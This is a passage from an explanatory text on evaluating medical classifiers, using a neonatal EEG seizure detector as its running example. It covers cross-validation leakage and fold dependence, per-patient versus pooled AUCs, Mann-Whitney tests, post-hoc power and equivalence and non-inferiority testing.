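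Developers can test for leaks without new patients by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients and running the whole procedure again. If nothing leaks, the AUC should be about 0.5. Thomson, Lescarbeau and colleagues (2015), in *Blood-based identification of non-responders to anti-TNF therapy in rheumatoid arthritis*, ran this test on a classifier that predicts which patients a drug will not help. Its cross-validated AUC was 0.71. With shuffled outcomes, the median AUC was 0.50, and only 11 of 1,000 runs exceeded 0.71. This is good evidence that the procedure found a real signal in those patients.

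### Why the folds are not independent

The margin of error for a cross-validated AUC is also misleading, because people usually calculate it as if the patients' scores, or the results of the folds, were independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, each temporary detector trains on nine folds, and any two detectors have eight of those folds in common. In the Helsinki study, each temporary detector trained on about 71 of the 79 babies, and any two would have shared about 63. A few unusual babies in the shared data would affect both detectors in the same way, and would therefore affect nearly every test result. Each baby also helped to train nine of the detectors that scored other babies.

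Bates and colleagues write the effect as a formula for the average error over *n* patients in folds of *m*:

variance of the average = (1/*n*) × [*v* + (*m* − 1) × *s* + (*n* − *m*) × *d*]

Here *v* is the variance of one patient's error, *s* is the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and *d* is the covariance between two patients in different folds. The usual calculation uses only *v*. The covariances are typically positive and small, but *n* − *m* is large, so they add up.

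In their example, a logistic regression with 90 patients and 1,000 predictors, the usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of about 2.65. By the formula, an average correlation of less than 0.02 between patients' errors can produce this. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet that target.

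*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from the results of a single run for every possible distribution of data. This is because a single run contains only one set of folds. If the patients shared between training sets push all the fold results up together, the run looks exactly like one from a better procedure.

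The theorem rules out a universal unbiased formula, but useful approximations are still possible. Bates and colleagues mention a 2015 method that gives valid standard errors for cross-validated AUCs in large samples, though they doubt that such large-sample results hold for cohorts as small as the one in their example. Their own method takes more computation. It sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest, and records the difference between the resulting estimate and the error on the fold set aside. It repeats this for every fold in 200 random divisions of the data, then subtracts the part of the disagreement that comes from the small size of the fold set aside. In a repeat of the 90-patient setting, ordinary intervals missed the true error 28% of the time and the new ones missed it 13% of the time.

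Ignoring the dependence when comparing two cohorts makes the standard error too small. A test is then more likely to call the difference significant, which does not help a developer who hopes to find none. But an interval computed in the usual way is also too narrow, so a developer who quotes it as proof of a small loss in AUC is overconfident.

### Error bars in small cohorts

Dependence between folds adds to the imprecision that small cohorts already cause. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports that in brain imaging, cross-validated accuracy from 100 samples has error bars of around ±10 percentage points, and that the standard error across folds strongly understates them. Most of this error comes from the sample size alone. Even with 100 independent test cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the usual binomial interval is about ±8.5 points.

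*Validating the validation* (2020), a reanalysis of drug-discovery models, adapted Varoquaux's simulation to the AUC. It simulated data on which a linear support vector machine reaches an AUC of 0.75, then compared the cross-validated AUC with the model's AUC on 10,000 new cases, repeating this 1,000 times. Like Varoquaux, it concluded that cross-validation understates the error.

Results from patient data are similar. *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions* (2024) used records from digital mental health programmes and found that the standard deviation of the AUC between folds was 0.20 with 100 patients, 0.10 with 400 and 0.03 with 3,654. Averaging over the folds reduces this variation, but by less than it would if the folds were independent. Kartali and colleagues (2026) found a standard deviation between folds of 17 percentage points around a sensitivity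 of 74%. They attribute this to differences between patients, so a better algorithm may not remove it.

With errors of this size, an observed AUC gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two small cohorts could reflect a true gap of zero or one three times as large.

### Counting the uncertainty in the detector itself

The margin of error on the held-out AUC can count only the chance variation in which patients were held out, or also the chance variation in which patients were used for training. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, describe two ways to view a model. If it is a fixed product, its development history does not matter and the usual interval is right. It can also be viewed as the output of a pipeline that would have produced a different model from a different sample of patients. They argue for reporting the uncertainty under both views, because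 popular models get updated and redeveloped, and the next version may perform differently.

Their method splits the variance of a performance measure into a model part and a validation part, which add up to the total. For a regression model, the fitting software supplies the coefficients and their uncertainty. The researchers draw thousands of alternative sets of coefficients consistent with the training data and run each resulting model on the same validation patients. The model part is the variance of the AUC across these models. The validation part is the usual sampling variance of the AUC, averaged over the models.

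They demonstrate it by predicting death within 30 days in GUSTO, a large data set of heart attack patients. They developed a model on one region (1,231 patients, 99 deaths) and validated it on another (1,717 patients, 95 deaths).

| | Standard deviation of the AUC | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model part | 0.0190 | 36% |
| Validation part | 0.0252 | 64% |
| Total | 0.0316 | 100% |

The AUC in the validation region was 0.780. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.732 to 0.828, and the interval that counts both parts is about 30% wider, from 0.718 to 0.842. Even with 1,717 patients, the data are consistent with anything from a mediocre AUC to a good one, because the number of deaths, 95, limits the precision.

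The cross-validated AUC averages over several detectors, so it measures the training procedure, while the usual interval for the held-out AUC treats the detector as fixed. A developer who uses the gap between the two AUCs to claim that the procedure produces detectors that generalise needs a wider interval, which also accounts for variation between the detectors it could produce. A hospital that wants to know how this one detector did on the held-out patients can use the usual, narrower interval.

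The model part was larger for other measures. It made up 78% of the variance for the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with cohorts from 680 to 20,415 patients. For the AUC, the validation part dominated whenever the two cohorts were the same size. Enlarging the validation cohort reduced the total variance much more than enlarging the development cohort did, so developers who want a precise AUC gain more from collecting held-out patients.

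Both intervals reflect uncertainty from the finite number of patients and assume that the developers fixed their modelling strategy in advance. Neither accounts for how performance would change in a third region, where patients and treatment may differ again.

### Leaving out whole hospitals

Developers with data from several hospitals can include the change of hospital in the cross-validation estimate. They leave out one hospital at a time instead of random patients, train on the others, and test on the one left out. The cross-validation then measures the differences between sites, which would otherwise be a hidden part of the AUC gap. Saeb and colleagues recommend this whenever the goal is to move a detector from one clinical site to another.

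Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) used the design in *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer*. Their detector uses ordinary microscope slides to predict whether a bowel tumour has a DNA-repair defect that affects treatment. They had 8,343 patients in nine cohorts, mostly from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, with others from the US and Israel. They trained nine neural networks, each on eight cohorts, and tested each on the remaining cohort. For comparison, they ran three-fold cross-validation within each cohort.

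| Cohort | Patients | AUC within the cohort, cross-validated | AUC when left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACHS, Germany | 2,039 | 0.91 | 0.89 | +0.02 |
| QUASAR, UK | 1,774 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| TCGA, US | 426 | 0.79 | 0.91 | −0.12 |
| NLCS, Netherlands | 2,098 | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| YCR-BCIP, UK | 805 | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Düsseldorf, Germany | 196 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| MECC, Israel | 683 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
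| Mannheim, Germany | 35 | 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.06 |
| Munich, Germany | 287 | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

In seven of the nine cohorts, networks trained on the other cohorts did better than networks trained on the cohort's own patients, probably because they had more training data. In the TCGA cohort, each within-cohort network was trained on about 284 patients, while the network trained on the other cohorts had 7,917. Echle and colleagues read the comparable figures as evidence of robustness, and the high AUCs on left-out cohorts do support that. However, the small or negative gaps do not show that performance is unaffected by a change of site, because any loss in performance is combined with the gain from at least four times as much training data.

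The left-out AUCs range from 0.74 to 0.96, and this range is more useful to the next hospital than any average. The lowest, 0.74, was for the Israeli cohort, but a detector trained on that cohort's own patients scored only 0.70. The cohort's slides or patients therefore seem to be hard for this method, and poor transfer between sites is a less likely cause of the low score.

Thomson and colleagues applied the same idea to much smaller cohorts, using four data sets with 116 patients in total, 32 of whom did not respond to the drug. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation gave a median AUC of 0.71, and leaving out one data set at a time gave a mean of 0.71. The AUCs for the four left-out cohorts were 0.82, 0.90, 0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier was close to guessing in two of them. By the usual reasoning, the matching averages would still mean that the classifier generalises perfectly, and Thomson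 and colleagues do conclude that it can predict response in an independent cohort about as well as in cross-validation.

Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have failed in some cohorts, or that the spread may come from small numbers. The intervals for the two weak cohorts, 0.26 to 0.87 and 0.34 to 0.80, are too wide to tell which. Thomson and colleagues also point out that the classifiers in this test were trained on only 72 to 101 patients, so the results should understate the performance of one trained on all 116. The average hides the differences between cohorts, which appear only in the separate figures for each.

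Leaving out hospitals in turn is still cross-validation. It scores several detectors, each trained without some of the sites, rather than the final detector trained on all of them. It also estimates performance at a new hospital that resembles those in the collection. Four or even nine sites are a small sample, and they are usually hospitals that already take part in research and share data.

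## Per-patient AUCs and rank tests

A detector's AUC varies between patients as well as between hospitals. The Helsinki developers used a Mann-Whitney U test to compare 39 per-baby AUCs from the training cohort with 24 from the held-out cohort. The test was a sensible choice for values of this kind, but with so few babies, only a large drop in AUC would reliably have produced a significant result.

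### The shape of per-patient AUCs

An AUC cannot exceed 1, so if a detector is good, most patients' AUCs are just below 1, and the few patients on whom it fails have much lower ones. Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, tested a detector developed in Cork on recordings its developers had not used, from 70 newborns in Cork and London. Among the 35 babies with seizures, the median AUC was 0.945. The highest, 0.999, was 0.054 above the median, and the lowest, 0.684, was 0.261 below it.

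The Helsinki values are skewed in the same direction. In the training cohort, the upper quartile (the value that a quarter of the babies exceed) was 0.009 above the median, and the lower quartile was 0.078 below it.

A normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that many standard tests assume, describes such values badly. The same problem affects per-patient sensitivity in *Power and Phase Fusion Spectrogram with Three-Dimensional Convolution and Vision Transformer*, a recent seizure-detection study. Sensitivity was exactly 100% in 15 of 23 patients. The average was 98.68% with a standard deviation of 2.97 points, so a patient one standard deviation above the average would have a sensitivity of 101.65%.

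The mean and median per-patient AUC can differ when the distribution has a long tail. *Supplementary Information* (Elliott, 2021), which accompanies a thesis on seizure detection, lists the results of several classifiers for each patient. Only 13 of the 21 patients had seizures, so only they have an AUC. The summary figures below are calculated from that list.

| Classifier | Median AUC | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
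|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.994 | 0.913 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.964 |

The random forest detected no seizures in two of the 13 patients. Those two failures lowered its mean AUC by eight points but hardly changed the median.

### Patients, not seconds, are the sample

The Helsinki held-out cohort contains 2,080 hours of EEG, or about 7.5 million seconds. Seconds from one baby resemble each other because they share a brain injury, a set of electrodes and a course of drugs. Treating every second as independent evidence would shrink the margin of error on any AUC almost to zero, but a claim about new patients needs evidence from many patients.

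Statisticians call such data clustered. *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis* explains that the intraclass correlation measures how alike the values within a cluster are, and that the effective sample size is smaller than the number of measurements. The usual correction divides that number by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (measurements per patient − 1) × intraclass correlation

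*Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing*, a study of low blood potassium during dialysis, applies the design effect formula to 231 measurements from 29 patients, about eight each. The intraclass correlation was 0.262, which gives a design effect of 2.82, so the 231 measurements were equivalent to about 82 independent ones. By the same formula, no number of measurements from those 29 patients could be equivalent to more than 29/0.262, or about 111. The formula is only approximate for an AUC, but the same limit explains why recording each baby for longer cannot substitute for recording more babies.

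The choice of test patients can also change the AUC a great deal. Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors*, scored each of 17 newborns with a detector trained on the other 16. The AUCs ranged from 0.915 to 0.993, with a mean of 0.963. They point out that they could have reported 0.988 by testing on one particular group of four babies. The four lowest-scoring babies would have given 0.928. Either test set would have contained more than 40 hours of EEG.

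A pooled AUC can still have a valid standard error. Obuchowski published a method for calculating one in 1997, and *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a software guide, reproduces the original example, in which two readers looked for disease in 65 arteries from 36 patients. The method finds the share of healthy arteries that each diseased artery outranks, and the share of diseased arteries that outrank each healthy artery. It then adds up these shares within each patient. The AUC uses every artery, but the method calculates the standard error from how much the patients' totals vary.

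The first reader's AUC was 0.984, with a 95% interval from 0.963 to 1.005. The upper end is impossible because an AUC can't exceed 1. The interval goes past 1 because it assumes a bell curve, which doesn't fit an AUC this close to 1.

According to *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated tests on pigs, the traditional method ignores the clusters, so its intervals miss the true AUC more often than they should when each animal supplies several results.

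### Why pooled and per-patient AUCs can move in opposite directions

A per-patient AUC compares a baby's seizure seconds with the same baby's other seconds. A pooled AUC also compares one baby's seizure seconds with another baby's non-seizure seconds. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, who work on credit and fraud models, write the pooled AUC as a weighted sum over all pairs of groups. For babies *i* and *j*,

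pooled AUC = sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × AUC(*i*, *j*)

Here AUC(*i*, *j*) is the chance that a random seizure second from baby *i* outranks a random non-seizure second from baby *j*. The weight *w*(*i*, *j*) is baby *i*'s share of all seizure seconds multiplied by baby *j*'s share of all non-seizure seconds. The per-patient AUCs are the terms in which *i* and *j* are the same baby. If 28 babies contributed equally, those terms would carry 1/28 of the weight, or less than 4%, and comparisons between different babies would carry the rest.

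Two tiny cohorts show the effect. The scores in the second are Sudjianto and Liu's own example, recast as babies.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Baby A, seizure scores | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Baby A, non-seizure scores | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Baby B, seizure scores | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Baby B, non-seizure scores | 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Mean per-patient AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.75 | 0.89 |

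In the first cohort, the detector ranks each baby's seconds perfectly, but baby A's scores are all higher than baby B's. Baby A's non-seizure score is therefore higher than baby B's seizure score, which lowers the pooled AUC. In the second cohort, the detector is no better than chance on baby B, but the easy comparisons with baby A keep the pooled AUC high. From the first cohort to the second, the per-patient average falls by 0.25 and the pooled AUC rises by 0.14.

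In Helsinki, too, the median per-patient AUC fell while the pooled AUC rose. Part of the reason may be that babies with long seizures dominate the pooled AUC, whereas the median counts each baby once. In the held-out cohort, the experts marked 163 minutes of seizure in the baby at the upper quartile and 11 minutes in the baby at the lower quartile, so the first baby contributes about 15 times as many seizure seconds to the pooled AUC as the second.

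Which figure matters more depends on how doctors see the output. *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, on the Cork detector, recommends averaging per-patient AUCs if staff see a continuous trace of seizure probability, because they can compare each baby's rises with that baby's own baseline. If the detector gives only yes-or-no alarms, every patient will share one threshold, so the paper recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity over the patients at each threshold and computing one AUC from those averages.

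The Helsinki detector gives yes-or-no marks, so an AUC that applies the same thresholds to every baby suits it better than the median per-patient AUC. The pooled AUC does this, and its rise counts in the detector's favour. But it gives more weight to babies with more seizure time, so good results on a few babies with hours of seizure could account for the rise.

### The Mann-Whitney U test, step by step

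Suppose a detector has AUCs of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.70 on five training patients, and 0.985, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90 on four held-out patients. The Mann-Whitney test starts by ranking all nine AUCs together.

| AUC | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | training | held-out | held-out | training | held-out | training | training | held-out | training |
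| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

1. Add the ranks of the training patients: 1 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 9 = 27.
2. Subtract the lowest total that five patients could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The result, *U* = 12, is the number of pairs in which the training patient has the higher AUC.
3. Divide by the number of pairs, 5 × 4 = 20. The result, 0.60, estimates the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random training patient has a higher AUC than a random held-out patient. A value of 0.5 means no tendency either way.
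4. Work out how often chance alone would give a result at least this far from 0.5. There are 126 ways to deal nine ranks into groups of five and four. In 46 of them *U* is 12 or more, and in another 46 it is 8 or less, so the p-value is 92/126, or 0.73.

With cohorts this small, the training patients would have to win at least 19 of the 20 pairs for a significant result.

The AUC is calculated from the same count as in step 2, so the Helsinki analysis uses the Mann-Whitney statistic at two levels. It compares seizure seconds with non-seizure seconds within each baby, and then training babies with held-out babies.

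Ranks suit skewed values because no single patient can dominate the result, but they don't reflect how badly a detector fails. If the worst training patient had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.89 instead of 0.70, the ranks and the p-value would be the same. In this example, that one patient makes the mean AUC lower in the training cohort (0.918) than in the held-out cohort (0.946), while the ranks favour the training cohort.

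### A tendency to be larger

The test can detect only a probability of superiority other than 0.5. Karch writes that psychologists often use it in a flawed way, and usually present it as a test of equal distributions or equal medians. The manual for Stata's *ranksum* command, which runs the test, also describes the hypothesis as equal distributions.

The rank test is a test of medians if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Per-patient AUCs cannot meet this condition when they are near the maximum of 1. Adding 0.026 to every held-out AUC in Helsinki would make the two medians equal, but it would also put the top quarter of the babies' AUCs above 1.

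If the two AUC distributions have different shapes, the medians and the rank test can disagree. For example, two cohorts of 21 patients could both have a median AUC of 0.98. In the first, ten patients are above 0.99 and ten are between 0.96 and 0.97. In the second, ten are between 0.981 and 0.989 and ten are between 0.85 and 0.95. When each patient in the first cohort is paired with each in the second, the first cohort's patient has the higher AUC in 73% of pairs. The p-value is about 0.01, although the medians are identical.

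The opposite case is worse for anyone who relies on the test to catch failures. Suppose every training patient has an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98, while half the held-out patients are above 0.98 and half are at 0.60. If each training patient is paired with each held-out patient, the held-out patient has the higher AUC in exactly half the pairs, so the probability of superiority is 0.5 and the p-value is 1. The developers would find no difference in AUC, although the detector is close to useless for half of the new patients.

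### What 39 and 24 babies can show

If there is no real difference between cohorts, the standard error of the probability of superiority depends only on their sizes, *m* and *n*:

standard error = √[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12 × *m* × *n*)]

For groups of 39 and 24 babies, the standard error is √(64/11,232), or about 0.075. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5, which means below about 0.35 or above about 0.65. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from 0.5, so training babies would need to have a higher AUC than held-out babies in about 71% of pairs.

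The same arithmetic shows how many complete failures the test could miss. Suppose the detector does worse on *k* of the 24 held-out babies than on any training baby, and works as well as before on the rest. The probability of superiority is then expected to be 0.5 + *k*/48. With seven such babies it is 0.646, and the p-value is about 0.053. The detector could therefore fail on seven of the 24 babies (29%) and still generalise by the developers' rule.

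Tapani and colleagues do not report the probability of superiority, but their medians and quartiles allow a rough estimate. The quartiles were 0.908 and 0.995 in the training cohort and 0.896 and 0.980 in the held-out cohort. If the AUCs are spread evenly between these points, the training baby had the higher AUC in about 62% of pairs, which would give a p-value of about 0.12 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.47 to 0.76. This is consistent with their non-significant result. The interval includes both no loss and a loss so widespread that the training baby has the higher AUC in three pairs out of four. Ruling out such a loss requires a test with a stated margin, such as an equivalence test.

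### Small differences near the ceiling

The Helsinki median AUC fell by only 0.026, but the share of wrongly ordered pairs, which is 1 minus the AUC, nearly tripled. The same drop from 0.750 to 0.724 would raise that share by only about a tenth.

In a 77-hour recording, an AUC of 0.986 means that a seizure second scores, on average, below about 65 minutes of seizure-free EEG. At 0.960, it scores below about three hours.

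The loss also looks large when measured as the distance between seizure and non-seizure scores. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.986 would put their centres 3.1 standard deviations apart, and 0.960 would put them 2.5 apart. The same loss of separation would lower an AUC of 0.75 to 0.59.

A rank test gives the same result whether one uses the AUC, its distance from 1 or the separation, because all three rank the patients from best to worst in the same order. This is an advantage over a t-test, whose result would change with the scale. But developers who quote "0.026" as evidence of a small loss have chosen the scale on which the loss looks smallest.

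### Reporting a comparison of per-patient AUCs

A rank test is a good choice when the two cohorts contain different patients, the per-patient AUCs are skewed or bunched at a ceiling, and the question is whether patients in one cohort tend to have lower AUCs. It is a poor choice if the question is how much the average AUC drops or how low the worst patients' AUCs are. When developers test two detectors on the same patients, a paired test is better.

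The ordinary Mann-Whitney test can also give misleading p-values if AUCs are more spread out in one cohort than in the other, especially if the cohorts also differ in size. The Brunner-Munzel test, a variant from 2000, estimates the spread of each cohort from the data and allows ties, which occur when several patients have an AUC of exactly 1. It works well when the smaller cohort has at least 20 to 30 patients. The 24 held-out babies in Helsinki are near that limit.

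Developers should report the probability of superiority and its interval alongside the p-value. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, developed intervals that agree with the test, so the interval excludes 0.5 when the result is significant. They provide free software to calculate them.

The bootstrap is the natural tool for pooled AUCs. It redraws patients at random from the cohort, with repeats, and measures how much the AUC varies. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients 2,000 times, keeping all the images of each patient drawn, so the margin of error reflects the number of patients rather than the number of images.

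Tapani and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare versions of their detector, but wrote that they could not compare bootstrapped distributions between different data sets. Such a comparison is possible if each cohort is resampled separately. Here, developers would resample the 79 babies in the training cohort and the 28 in the held-out cohort, compute a pooled AUC for each, take the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The babies need no pairing because the two cohorts were sampled independently. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) resamples patients within each cohort in this way to get a standard error for every cohort.

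Tapani and colleagues published intervals that allow a rough version of this calculation. The pooled AUC was 0.955 in the training cohort (0.928 to 0.977) and 0.967 in the held-out cohort (0.953 to 0.974). The standard errors are therefore about 0.0125 and 0.005, or 0.014 for the difference when combined. The held-out AUC was higher by 0.012, with an interval from about −0.015 to +0.039, so a fall of more than 0.015 in the pooled AUC is unlikely. This is better evidence for the detector than the non-significant rank test, because it puts a limit on the loss. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, since it ignores the dependence between cross-validation folds.

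No summary figure can replace a plot of every patient's AUC. The Helsinki quartiles imply that about six of the 24 held-out babies had an AUC below 0.896, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the lowest was 0.88 or 0.55. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) found in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* that the AUC is the most commonly reported measure for newborn seizure detectors and often the only one.

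Developers also need to describe the patients who have no AUC. In Elliott's list, the random forest marked the entire recording of one seizure-free patient as seizure. This was its worst failure, but it did not affect the AUC. Elliott attributes another patient's many false alarms to large electrical artefacts in the recording, which suggests what might be fixed.

Even a plot of every baby's AUC can show only the failures that occur in the cohort. If a detector fails on one baby in 50, there is about a 62% chance that a cohort of 24 will include no such baby.

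## Non-significance, equivalence tests and the sample sizes they need

A p-value above 0.05 means that an AUC gap as large as the observed one would not be unusual if the detector worked equally well in both populations. The same gap might be just as common if the detector's AUC had fallen by 0.05 or 0.10, so readers cannot tell from the p-value alone which losses the data rule out.

### Absence of evidence

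*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns doctors against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Its example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered clinically worthwhile existed. A test at the 5% level comes out significant that often when the treatments are identical, so this one carried almost no information about whether they differed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

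Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect can do harm. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, so most looked negative. A pooled analysis showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors had been slow to recognise their value.

Three decades later, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, still count this among the most widespread misreadings in science. They point out that when a result is non-significant, there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may be too small or noisy to detect one. The same two explanations apply when cross-validated and held-out AUCs are compared, but the developers always assume the favourable one when they apply their rule.

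### Fewer patients make the claim easier

The rule also makes it easier for developers to claim that a detector generalises if they test it on fewer patients. The table gives the chance of finding "no significant difference", and so of concluding that the detector generalises, when its true AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and when it falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The figures use the usual formula for the standard error of an AUC and treat the two AUCs as independent.

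| Positive and negative patients in each cohort | True loss of 0.10 | True loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 83% | 95% |
| 50 and 50 | 64% | 95% |
| 100 and 100 | 38% | 94% |
| 400 and 400 | under 1% | 92% |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0% | 28% |

If a non-significant difference in AUC is taken to show that a detector generalises, the conclusion depends heavily on sample size. With 20 positive and 20 negative patients in each cohort, a detector whose AUC has fallen by 0.1 would still pass five times out of six. With 10,000 of each, a detector whose AUC has fallen by only 0.01 would usually fail. The rule therefore puts developers who collect more data at a disadvantage.

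### Why the observed power does not help

Some researchers answer this criticism by calculating the power of their test after the fact. They assume that the true difference equals the observed one and work out how often a study like theirs would find it significant. If this "observed power" is high, they argue, the non-significant result is good evidence of no difference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment.

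Hoenig and Heisey showed that the p-value determines observed power. In the simplest kind of test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%. A p-value of 0.12, the rough figure for the Helsinki per-patient AUCs, gives about 34%, whatever the detector or number of babies. Non-significant results therefore have low observed power in ordinary tests, so nobody can truthfully cite high observed power alongside one as support for equality. Higher observed power also goes with a lower p-value, which is stronger evidence that a difference exists. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

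A more respectable version calculates the power to detect a loss that would matter, rather than the observed difference, but a non-significant result does not necessarily rule out that loss even when the power is high. Hoenig and Heisey give a counterexample, which translates into AUCs as follows. The observed loss is 0.040 with a standard error of 0.0205, so the result just misses significance and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.080. The power to detect a loss of 0.08 is 97%, which suggests that a loss that large is very unlikely, but 0.08 lies inside the interval and is still compatible with the data.

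Requiring a non-significant difference also penalises more precise studies. Suppose an AUC loss of 0.05 would matter. In one study, the standard error is 0.0178, which gives 80% power to detect that loss. An observed loss of 0.034 is not significant, so the detector passes, although the 95% interval extends to 0.069. A second study has far more patients and a standard error of 0.005. Its observed loss of 0.012 is significant, so the detector fails, although the 95% interval (0.002 to 0.022) rules out a loss of 0.05.

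Power calculations are still the right tool for planning a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) rightly notes that critics of observed power should not condemn every power calculation made after data collection. One can calculate at any time the chance of detecting a loss of a given size with 39 and 24 babies, because it depends on the design and not on the result. Hoenig and Heisey argue that once the data are in, the confidence interval shows which losses remain plausible, and a power calculation adds nothing to it.

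### The two one-sided tests procedure

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes no difference, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference in AUC is at least as large as a chosen margin. The margin is the largest difference that the developers would accept, and they may claim equivalence only if they can reject this assumption. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann set out in 1987 for comparing generic drugs with the originals.

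For example, suppose the margin is 0.05, the cross-validated AUC is 0.90, the held-out AUC is 0.88, and the standard error of the difference is 0.015.

1. Test the hypothesis that the detector lost 0.05 or more. The observed loss of 0.02 is 0.03 below the margin, which is 2 standard errors, so the one-sided p-value is 0.023.
2. Test the hypothesis that the detector gained 0.05 or more. The observed result is 0.07 away from that, or 4.7 standard errors, so the p-value is tiny.
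3. Take the larger of the two p-values, 0.023. It is below 0.05, so the AUCs are equivalent within the margin of 0.05.

A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. The 90% interval for the loss is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.015, or −0.005 to 0.045, which lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Running two tests requires no correction because the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once. Knopov and Shvai (2026) prove in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that the interval check and the two tests always agree. They recommend reporting the interval because it also shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

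If the same AUCs came from a quarter as many patients, the standard error would double to 0.03. The ordinary p-value would rise from 0.18 to 0.50, which could be misread as stronger support for equality. The equivalence p-value would rise from 0.023 to 0.16, and the 90% interval would run from −0.03 to 0.07. The developers could then conclude neither that the AUCs differ nor that they are equivalent. In its announcement of the paper by Tomek and colleagues, the University of Oxford calls an inconclusive result "the honest answer" for a small or noisy study.

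### Equivalence or non-inferiority

Drug regulators use equivalence tests where a difference in either direction matters. For example, a generic drug that the body absorbs too well can be as dangerous as one it absorbs badly. A higher AUC on new patients does no harm, so the natural question for a detector is whether its AUC fell by more than the margin. This requires only step 1 of the procedure, which is called a non-inferiority test.

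The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) acknowledges that the term "non-inferiority" is misleading. A "non-inferior" drug may well be inferior, but not by more than the margin. A detector with a true AUC loss of 0.03 is non-inferior at a margin of 0.05.

The example detector, whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.75, would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 in 2% of studies with 20 positive and 20 negative patients in each cohort, and less often in larger studies. A detector whose AUC did not fall would pass in 14% of studies of that size, 36% of studies with 100 positive and 100 negative patients in each cohort, and 82% of studies with 400 of each. Developers of a good detector therefore gain by recruiting more patients under this test.

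Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can give different results for the Helsinki pooled AUCs. The earlier calculation gave a gain of 0.012 with a 95% interval from about −0.015 to +0.039, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.010 to +0.034. At a margin of 0.03, the detector is therefore non-inferior but not equivalent, because its AUC may have been more than 0.03 higher on the new babies. At a margin of 0.05, it is both non-inferior and equivalent.

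That calculation assumes symmetric intervals, but the published ones are asymmetric because AUCs cannot exceed 1. Combining the lower and upper arms separately gives an interval of −0.014 to +0.040 for the difference, so the assumption has little effect on the result. The interval is therefore better evidence than the reported p-value, although a higher AUC may only mean that the new babies were easier to classify.

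### How many patients the tests need

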